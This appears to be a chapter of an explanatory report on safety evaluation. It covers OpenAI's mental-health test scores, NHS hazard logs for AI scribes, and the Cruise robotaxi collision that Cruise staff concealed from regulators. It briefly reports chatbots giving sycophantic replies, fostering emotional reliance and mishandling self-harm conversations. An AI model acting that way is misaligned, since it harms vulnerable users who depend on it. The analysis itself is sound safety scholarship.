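On mental health, the automated scores imply that unacceptable replies fell by 89 per cent, more than twice the improvement the clinicians found. The automated tests measured improvement over the August GPT-5 model, while the clinicians measured it over GPT-4o. OpenAI had said in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 already handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o, so the clinicians should have found the larger improvement. A likely reason for the gap is the choice of test cases. OpenAI built the new tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly and then, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ran them retrospectively on the August model. Such tests make the old model look worse than it was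 in ordinary use. OpenAI estimated that in real conversations, undesired replies fell by 65 per cent on mental health and on self-harm, and by about 80 per cent on reliance.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, which OpenAI calls "fair". How good that is depends on how often they approved replies, since two clinicians who each approved 80 per cent at random would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An automated grader trained on such judgements could score replies very consistently without resolving the clinicians' disagreement about which replies are good.

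### The scores in 2026

OpenAI publishes a system card describing a model's safety tests with each major release. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) was the first system card for a regular release to include the new measures. The everyday model did slightly worse on mental health and reliance than the October version.

By 2026 OpenAI had made the tests harder. A simulated user now holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its answers, and OpenAI reports the share of all replies that comply with its policies. The table gives the results from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026).

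| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Newer models did not always score better. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on every measure, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored below GPT-5.1 on self-harm, the subject OpenAI had tested for longest. OpenAI advises against comparing scores between system cards because it keeps changing the tests and graders.

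The July card also includes a forecast for ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply and counted violations. It predicted that disallowed mental health replies would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent, which is still 200,000 in every billion replies.

In August OpenAI gave ChatGPT new default models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that release, shows GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 90.1 per cent on a hard test of self-harm replies, down from 96.7 per cent for the model it replaced. The share of failing replies tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent, and OpenAI called the decline statistically significant. OpenAI released the model because online experiments had shown no increase in undesired replies, and it promised to investigate the difference.

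The decision resembles the one in April 2025, when good results from live users also outweighed a warning. The one real improvement was that the online experiments in 2026 counted undesired replies, whereas the 2025 test had counted approval and usage. But seeing no increase in undesired replies is weak evidence that there was none. OpenAI itself had cautioned in the GPT-5.1 card that such measurements have wide error bars, because bad replies are rare and the test groups are small.

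OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports that the next flagship model improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three subjects. By then, OpenAI had also added separate tests for users under 18, including one for emotional reliance. All these scores rate the chatbot's replies. Finding out what happened to the people who received those replies would take follow-up studies of users.

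### Lawsuits, press coverage or research

OpenAI may have widened its tests because of lawsuits and bad publicity, with new research playing little part. The timing offers some support for this. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, sued the company in August 2025. OpenAI published its new measures two months later, and by late November it faced five wrongful death suits.

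Staff had also known about the danger for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the New York Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In early 2025 the company's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

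But lawsuits can't explain how the change began. OpenAI and MIT started their study of emotional attachment in the autumn of 2024. On May 2, 2025, three months before the Raine suit, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. The choice of new tests also suggests that the change had other causes. OpenAI already tested for suicide, the subject of the Raine case. The tests it added in October covered reliance, which the MIT study had examined, and delusions, which users and journalists had been reporting since the spring.

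Public reaction probably explains the speed better than the lawsuits. Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe, and testers had objected in April. But OpenAI reversed course only after users complained in public. The earlier research then gave OpenAI something to measure. Legal pressure may have made it publish sooner or in more detail, but the public timeline doesn't prove that.

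OpenAI widened its tests in October 2025, but it was still under commercial pressure to increase use of ChatGPT. That month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. If two versions both passed the new tests, staff would still have had a reason to choose the one that brought people back more often.

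## Hospital software in England: a hazard log for patients

OpenAI chose which harms to users it would test for. Hospitals in England have less freedom because the National Health Service (NHS) has a standard, DCB0160, for introducing new software. Under this standard, a hospital lists the ways the software could injure patients and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Staff keep the list in a hazard log, a type of risk register that scores each failure by its effect on patients, regardless of the cost to the hospital.

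AI scribes transcribe a consultation and draft the medical note. They are a demanding test of this method because a wrong word in the note can injure someone months later, when a different doctor relies on it.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The hazard log supports a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a scribe in a hospital's outpatient clinics, the parts might be:

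- Claim: the scribe is acceptably safe for drafting notes in these clinics.
- Argument: staff searched systematically for hazards, controls reduce each one to an acceptable level, and monitoring will reveal any that staff missed.
- Evidence: the hazard log, tests on local consultations, training records and audits of finished notes.

If the hospital tested the scribe only on patients who spoke fluent English, even excellent results would show little about consultations through an interpreter. In the simulated encounters of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters made 20 errors, and two commercial scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into the note. Ten of the errors misreported the patient's words. One scribe repeated eight of these and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language is unlikely to notice such an error when rereading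 the note. The hospital would have to exclude these consultations from its claim or find another control for them.

### One standard for the hospital, one for the manufacturer

DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy health software, and its companion, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. Each side appoints a clinical safety officer and keeps its own safety documents. For example, the manufacturer might know that its scribe drops short words in noisy rooms, but only the hospital knows which of its clinics are noisy. A hospital can ask for the manufacturer's documents and should receive them, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*.

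The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. NHS England, which publishes them, calls them mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a stricter duty to comply, which can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use those powers in future versions.

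DCB0160 defines harm as death, physical injury, psychological trauma, or damage to the health or well-being of a patient. That "of a patient" applies to every item is clear from the severity scale in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers a shared format for exchanging NHS patient data. The scale's column for the number of people harmed is headed "Patients Affected". The definition resembles the one in Guide 51 but leaves out property, the environment and everyone who isn't a patient.

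### From a hazard to a score

The clinical safety officer must currently be a registered health or care professional, such as a doctor, nurse or social worker. The officer and the people who will use the software look at each step of the work and ask what could go wrong and what would then happen to a patient. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests initial hazards to consider, including missing information, late notes, and a patient's hypothetical remark that the AI scribe records as a confirmed diagnosis.

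The officer then rates the severity of each hazard. On the scale in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, which also appears on an NHS England page, the rating rises by one level if more than one patient is affected.

| Harm to each patient | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury with quick recovery, slight upset or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |
| Minor injury with slow recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
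| Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
| Death, permanent incapacity, or severe injury with slow recovery | Major | Catastrophic |

Money doesn't appear on this scale. A patient's death is "Major" whether or not the family sues, so the score doesn't depend on how much of the harm the deployer has to pay for.

A matrix combines severity with likelihood:

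| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A risk rated 5 is unacceptable. The hospital must eliminate or reduce a risk rated 4, and may accept a 3 only if reducing it further is impractical. It may accept a 2 if the cost of reducing it further outweighs the benefit, and a 1 needs no action. The officer adds controls, scores the hazard again and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

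### A reversed allergy

If a patient says, "I'm not allergic to penicillin," and the scribe drops the word "not", the note records an allergy the patient doesn't have, and a later doctor may choose a less suitable antibiotic. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a patient who is allergic could receive penicillin and die. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports one such mistake in a test on simulated medication histories, where the scribe recorded an allergy to prawns as no known allergy.

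The table scores both errors, with invented judgements of likelihood.

| | Scribe invents an allergy | Scribe misses an allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the patient | Second-choice antibiotic with unpleasant side effects | Fatal reaction to penicillin |
| Severity | Minor | Major |
| Likelihood without new controls | Medium | Medium |
| Initial rating | 2 | 3 |
| New controls | Doctor reads the note before approving it | The same, and the doctor confirms allergies with the patient and enters them by hand |
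| Likelihood with controls | Low | Very low |
| Remaining rating | 1 | 2 |

The invented allergy may deserve a higher score, because it could also be fatal if the patient later has a life-threatening infection and the second-choice drug works less well. A clinician can judge better than a software engineer how often this might happen.

For the missed allergy, reading the note might reduce the likelihood only from medium to low, which would leave the rating at 3. The extra controls bring the rating down to 2. The hospital can then accept the risk if further reduction isn't worth the cost.

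Two competent officers could still fill in the log differently. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026), by Safehand, a consultancy that trains people to use the standards, describes widespread confusion about the "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" columns in NHS England's template. If doctors already confirm allergies with every patient, one officer might count that as an existing control and give the missed allergy an initial rating of 2. Another might start at 3 and count the check only later. The second log would appear to show that the project had reduced the risk, although patients would be equally safe in both cases.

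The likelihood levels also have no numbers attached. "Low", for instance, means that something could happen but on the great majority of occasions will not, so the rating depends on what the officer counts as an occasion. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 patients a year tell a hospital's doctors about a drug allergy, and the scribe records 1 in 500 of them as having none. Doctors correct 16 of the 20 wrong notes, and each of the remaining four has a 1 in 400 chance of leading to a death. The hospital can then expect 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century. "Very low" seems a fair description, which makes the rating 2.

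If 100 similar hospitals used the same scribe, they could expect one death a year between them. The chance of at least one death in any year would be about 63 per cent, which fits "high" and gives a rating of 4. Every hospital could correctly accept the risk in its own log, but a manufacturer that scored all its customers together would have to reduce the risk. Each hospital would also see too few errors to notice a pattern. NHS England's guidance partly addresses this by directing hospitals to report safety problems through local systems that feed a national database of patient safety events.

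Cost can still affect whether a hospital accepts a risk. On the same figures, a further £30,000-a-year check that caught all four remaining errors would cost £3 million for each death it prevented. A hospital might reasonably decline to pay for it. But the hospital would be weighing the cost against a patient's life, whereas the invented bank in the fraud example weighed the cost of a check against its own savings on complaints.

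### How often scribes get it wrong

Published error rates give the officer only a rough idea of the likelihood. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found invented content in 1.47 per cent and omissions at a rate of 3.45 per cent. They judged 44 per cent of the invented content significant, meaning that it could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

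The rate of significant inventions per sentence is therefore 0.0147 × 0.44, or about 0.65 per cent. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one significant invention is 1 − (1 − 0.0065)²⁰, or about 12 per cent. At that rate, a clinic that writes 100 notes a day would produce about 12 such notes daily.

Other studies count different things. The vision-enabled scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or about 2 per cent. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth, and in others it confused combination drugs. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published rates of invented content from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent, and a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patient safety. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products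 for primary care and found that all of them left something out.

In August 2026 Fox, Markham, Lail and Karotsieris posted a preprint called "One note in three". They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). The preprint's headline figure depends on its stated method of counting errors. In one test scenario, a clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. Like the reversed allergy, this error appears in a fluent sentence that looks as plausible as a correct one.

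Healthwatch England, a body that represents patients, reportedly found AI scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). This is useful evidence that the hazard is real, but it can't be used to estimate likelihood without a count of the notes checked.

Stanciuc also reports that 27 scribes are in use and that none is regulated as a medical device. This seems to conflict with NHS England's guidance, under which a scribe that summarises consultations would probably qualify as one. NHS England's supplier registry also requires at least Class 1 registration with the medicines and devices regulator. Class 1 is the lowest-risk category, and manufacturers generally declare their own compliance, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The registry also relies on self-certification, and NHS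 England checks only that suppliers' submissions are complete, so a hospital can't treat a listing as proof that a scribe is safe.

The main control is the clinician's review, and the evidence for it is limited. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it. But the clinicians audited their own notes, so the study would probably miss errors they had already overlooked. NHS England lists overreliance on the tool as a separate risk. If doctors in the invented hospital caught ten of the 20 reversed allergies instead of 16, expected deaths would rise from one in 100 years to one in 40. An officer might still call that "very low" and leave the rating at 2.

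### Harms that belong in other documents

A scribe can also harm people in ways that the hazard log was not designed to record. The hospital has other documents for most of these harms.

| Harm | Who bears it | Where it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors stay late to correct drafts | Staff | Workplace risk assessment and corporate risk register |
| A supplier leaks recordings | Patients | Data protection impact assessment |
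| The scribe records a relative's private remarks | The relative | Data protection impact assessment |
| Connecting the scribe to patient records costs more than planned | The hospital | Business case and corporate risk register |
| A patient sues over a wrong note | The hospital | Supplier contract and corporate risk register |
| People avoid the clinic because they object to recording | Patients who stay away | Monitoring plan, and the hazard log if their health could suffer |

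A data protection impact assessment is a written study of how using personal data could affect people. In its guidance, NHS England tells hospitals to complete one alongside the DCB0160 documents. Unlike the hazard log, it can cover anyone whose data the hospital handles, including a relative in the room.

A woman might take her elderly mother to an appointment and mention that she herself takes antidepressants. If the scribe attributes the remark to the mother, a doctor might later avoid a drug the mother needs. That harm belongs in the hazard log. The note also reveals the daughter's health to anyone who reads her mother's record, and that harm belongs in the data protection assessment. Labelling each speaker correctly would prevent the first harm but could make the second worse by identifying the daughter, while deleting her remark would prevent both.

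Notifying relatives is also difficult. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that explicit consent isn't required to use a scribe in a patient's own care, but that transparency is essential. A hospital that explains the scribe only in appointment letters will inform patients but may not reach their relatives.

The log covers some privacy harms. A leak that exposed a patient's history of abuse could cause severe psychological trauma, which the severity scale rates as "Considerable" for one patient and "Major" for several. If a leak caused the daughter the same distress, it would get no score.

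The hospital's own losses can also be substantial. NHS England warns that liability for AI products is largely untested and that the hospital may have to pay a claim if the supplier doesn't accept it or lacks enough insurance. A contract can move some of that cost to the supplier without changing the harm to the patient, so a new contract should have no effect on the hazard log.

Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, argue that scribes may take away moments when doctors do their clinical thinking. They accept an evaluation's finding, from more than 17,000 patient encounters, that scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation, but question whether these figures measure what matters. Their concern is plausible but hard to enter in a hazard log, because no single note would be wrong and any effect on patients might take years to appear.

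### What the review could change

NHS England is reviewing both standards. Between January and July 2025 it held 11 focus groups, which supported keeping the requirements mandatory but identified AI as one of several serious gaps. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation ran from June 29 to September 11, 2026. NHS England plans to publish a report on the responses and how it proposes to revise the standards. Until it issues new versions, hospitals work under the 2018 text, which NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) lists as active.

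Several of the 41 consultation questions could widen the log. They cover breaches of confidentiality, whether to replace the word "clinical", whether organisations should be accountable for risks that pass from one system to another, and whether safety assessments should consider accessibility. The question on AI is only about whether to extend the implementation guidance, so a "yes" might not create any new requirement.

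None of the questions is directly about whether harm to staff or relatives should count, but respondents could raise it under the open question on missing requirements. Safety engineers in other industries are similarly debating how far to widen the definition of "harm".

### One log or several documents

A narrow log has advantages. The named clinician responsible for it is trained to judge what a missed allergy could do, but may know little about employment law or software contracts. Keeping money out of the severity score also stops a manager from offsetting a patient's injury against the minutes a scribe saves.

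The weakness is that the business case and the hazard log can rely on conflicting assumptions. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and the scribe saves 2.5 minutes on each, or 50 minutes in total. The business case uses all 50 minutes for extra appointments. The hazard log gives the missed allergy a low score because doctors will check every note thoroughly. If a thorough check takes one minute longer than the quick check assumed in the savings estimate, the checks use up 20 of the 50 minutes. The finance manager and the clinical safety officer could each sign a document that looks accurate, but the doctor would have to either skip the thorough checks or work late.

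Adding staff workload to the severity scale wouldn't solve this. The officer needs to know about workload because it affects how well a control works. The officer can record it in the log as a cause of harm to patients without widening the definition of harm. The finance manager then has to confirm that the appointment schedule leaves time for the check.

To assess harms to people other than patients, a hospital needs somewhere to see all the documents together. RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, has part of such an arrangement. Its corporate matrix, *Appendix 10 Risk Matrix* (2023), scores physical and psychological harm to "patients, staff or public" on one scale, and the trust uses its existing risk procedures for clinical software wherever practical. A daughter's distress over a leaked remark could therefore get a score on the corporate matrix, if whoever writes the data protection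 assessment passes the risk on.

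## The Cruise robotaxi collision: harm to a pedestrian in a safety case

A hospital's hazard log covers harm to patients, who came to the hospital for care, but a driverless taxi can injure people who have no dealings with its operator. On the night of October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

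Cruise (2024) published two outside investigations of the collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for technical causes. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Neither firm assessed Cruise's safety engineering as a whole. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used both reports to reconstruct the collision from a safety engineer's point of view.

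### The collision, second by second

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are in seconds relative to the moment the robotaxi hit her.

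| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk; the robotaxi is doing 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane; it is doing 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake, from 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
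| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again and drags her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her. The robotaxi could have, but only by braking the instant she landed. Koopman argues that the robotaxi had earlier warnings. It sped up while she was in its lane because it predicted that she would leave the lane in time, although California law requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

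The second movement is harder to defend because Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

The robotaxi's software based its response to a collision partly on what the car had hit and where. The software no longer classified the woman as a person, but that didn't matter at this stage because it treated anything other than a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist. However, it wrongly determined that she had struck the side of the car, because it relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane.

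The car's programmed response to a side impact was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and should have stayed there, but an error in its map kept it from recognizing this. It waited a twentieth of a second before moving off. A camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

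### The missing hazard

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how a car that had hit a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of the AV" might pull over when it should stay still. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that, it said, would have kept the car stationary on October 2.

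That description closely fits one accident, but the wider hazard is a car moving after a collision when nobody knows where the victim is. Koopman's remedy is to locate every vulnerable person, including anyone under the car, before it moves at all. Engineers could adopt that rule without predicting how someone might end up on the ground. Waiting would also have caused little delay, since Cruise's remote staff in Arizona had live video within five seconds of the impact. A later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely.

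Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles by then, so the company could have expected at most 0.5 such collisions. Waymo reports that its fleet drives four million miles a week. At that mileage, a fleet with the same defect as Cruise's would have such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

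Cruise's software had a category for vulnerable road users and ranked collisions by the likelihood of injury, so too much attention to passengers doesn't explain the gap well. A focus on total crash rates explains more, at least about what happened after the collision. On October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. According to Cruise's filing, chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case".

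Pressure to keep traffic moving is a more plausible reason for the original design. In the recall report, Cruise describes the manoeuvre as a way to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision. Koopman suspects that Cruise chose it partly because earlier robotaxis had been criticised for stalling and blocking streets. This is an inference, because Cruise redacted much of Exponent's account of the pullover rules.

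### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning of October 3, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging. In a meeting to prepare for briefing officials, the company's deputy general counsel called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". Staff met the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that day, planning to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

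NHTSA received the full video that afternoon, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to the agency, even though the rules require post-crash details. City police, fire and transport officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the company meant to mislead anyone, but it did not interview the regulators. Cruise kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" even after its senior communications staff knew it had moved again.

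That night Cruise focused on its reputation. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and left out the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Executives spent hours correcting these reports, and Cruise's incident team took about two hours to raise the collision from "minor" to its top severity level. When the executives learned that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian, they decided not to tell the press, partly to avoid more coverage.

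The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including Vogt, and Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce. By January 2025, Cruise had ceased business operations, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the collision, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to stop operating.

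The hypothetical bank with the fraud filter bore only 4.8 per cent of its customers' losses. Cruise probably lost far more money than the victim did, which would put its internalised share well over 100 per cent. Most of Cruise's loss came from regulators' response, so an estimate of likely compensation would not have predicted so high a share.

### Reports about risk to children

In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported on internal Cruise safety documents. One contained the sentence "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children", according to InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*. During a test drive, the car reportedly recognised a child-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph (The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*). Cruise defended itself against the allegations (Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’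 Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*).

The quotations are good evidence that staff had identified a hazard to child pedestrians, but much weaker evidence of how often children were in danger, because a single test can't establish that frequency.

Data from outside Cruise were also poor. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2023, it described the number of relevant pedestrian incidents as "unknown", and 404 Media found that the agency had no easy way for people to report dangerous driving by autonomous cars. NHTSA later analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three of those caused injury. Cruise had called the October collision its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, so the two counts may cover different vehicles or periods. NHTSA did not give the pedestrians' ages in its summary.

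### Safer on average, or safer for each group

"Safer than human drivers overall" means that a fleet injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do, whoever those people are. A group-by-group claim is stricter because it requires a lower injury rate for each group: pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles. A fleet can have a lower overall rate than human drivers even if its rate for one group is higher, as in this invented city.

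| Injuries per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 800 | 400 | −50% |
| Pedestrians | 120 | 180 | +50% |
| Cyclists | 80 | 70 | −13% |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 | −35% |

The operator could truthfully advertise a 35 per cent reduction, but a safety case based on that claim would conceal 60 extra injuries to pedestrians.

The total also treats all injuries alike. Suppose 2 per cent of injuries to people in vehicles are serious, and 10 per cent of injuries to pedestrians and cyclists are. Serious injuries would then fall only from 36 to 33. If the share for pedestrians and cyclists were 15 per cent, there would be 42 serious injuries either way.

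Koopman criticises Cruise for relying on its overall record to keep its fleet on the road. The objection to the invented operator goes further, because its fleet moves risk from one group to another. The pedestrians did not agree to take on that risk, while some of those who gain chose to ride in a robotaxi. Children and people who can't afford a car may get little of the benefit and much of the risk.

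The reply is that rejecting the robotaxis would cause 350 more injuries for every 100 million miles. Real figures support the same argument. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has estimated that its fleet prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, grounding the fleet for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes. Many pedestrians also travel by car, so some of them might be safer overall even if robotaxis put them at greater risk on foot.

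This reply is strong if the only options are to accept the fleet as it is or ban it, but Cruise could also have made its cars wait for a remote operator after a collision. The invented fleet operator could keep its robotaxis off streets with many pedestrians while engineers improved the software, and still prevent many of the injuries to people in vehicles.

When analysts test a claim group by group, they can always divide the groups further, and each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. An operator therefore needs to choose the groups before it sees the results and give a reason for each, such as a known weakness in recognising children.

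### Waymo's results by type of road user

Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo's September 2026 update covers 271 million driverless miles. The company counts crashes involving its cars, regardless of fault. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo explaining that it compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas over the same period. The company uses Waymo benchmarks for surface streets.

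Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives the headline result, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the total for all injuries. The results for each group come from a Waymo safety page that appears to cover the same miles. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Crashes with injuries to | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
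|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93% | 87 | 94 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 86% | 56 | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 82% | 36 | 44 | 8 |
| Anyone | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |

These figures show no sign that Waymo has shifted risk onto people outside the car, and pedestrians have gained the most. If the groups don't overlap, the reduction for everyone else is about 80 per cent. Seven crashes is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction for pedestrians is probably between 85 and 97 per cent.

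By the same figures, human drivers would have had about 0.35 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles (94 ÷ 271), or 1.7 in five million miles. With so few crashes expected, Cruise hadn't driven far enough to show that its cars were safer or more dangerous for pedestrians than human drivers, whether it had one such crash or three.

An independent study supports the overall result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The gap varied widely by city. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco.

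Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped, so the results may not carry over to other roads. The pedestrian figure also combines adults and children. A safety case needs a search for hazards as well as crash statistics, because a good record doesn't rule out a rare defect. A failure that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has about a 7 per cent chance of not appearing in 271 million miles.

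### Whether to count more than physical harm

The woman's injuries were physical, so they would count under any definition of harm in safety engineering. Engineers have traditionally counted physical harm to people, property and the environment. Some public bodies and researchers now want AI safety to cover systemic harm too, meaning widespread damage to communities or institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of York, proposes adding psychological harm but not systemic harm.

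They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They deliberately set the threshold low enough to include frustration and sadness, but a system can still be safe if the risk of these is acceptable. Their main precedent is social media. After evidence linked the platforms to depression and eating disorders, the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defined harm as "physical or psychological". They cite similar harm from chatbots and argue that psychologists' tools are now good enough for a risk assessment.

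To show that existing methods are adequate, they draw a bow-tie diagram for a chatbot that produces abusive text. The unwanted event is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and controls that limit the damage go between the event and its consequences.

Engineers could draw the same diagram for a robotaxi that moves with someone underneath. The misjudged side impact and the map error would go on the left as causes, with a rule to wait for remote staff as a control. The harms on the right would include crush injuries, and trauma to the victim and witnesses. One control on that side would be an immediate call to the emergency services. Koopman found no sign that Cruise made one, and a bystander called instead.

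Fearnley and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out systemic harm. Such harm is indirect, takes years to appear and depends on politics and culture, so engineers can't estimate its likelihood from tests of a system. Including it would also overload the discipline. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety regulator also being responsible for preventing discrimination. They would leave social, political and economic harms to a broader field they call "ethical AI".

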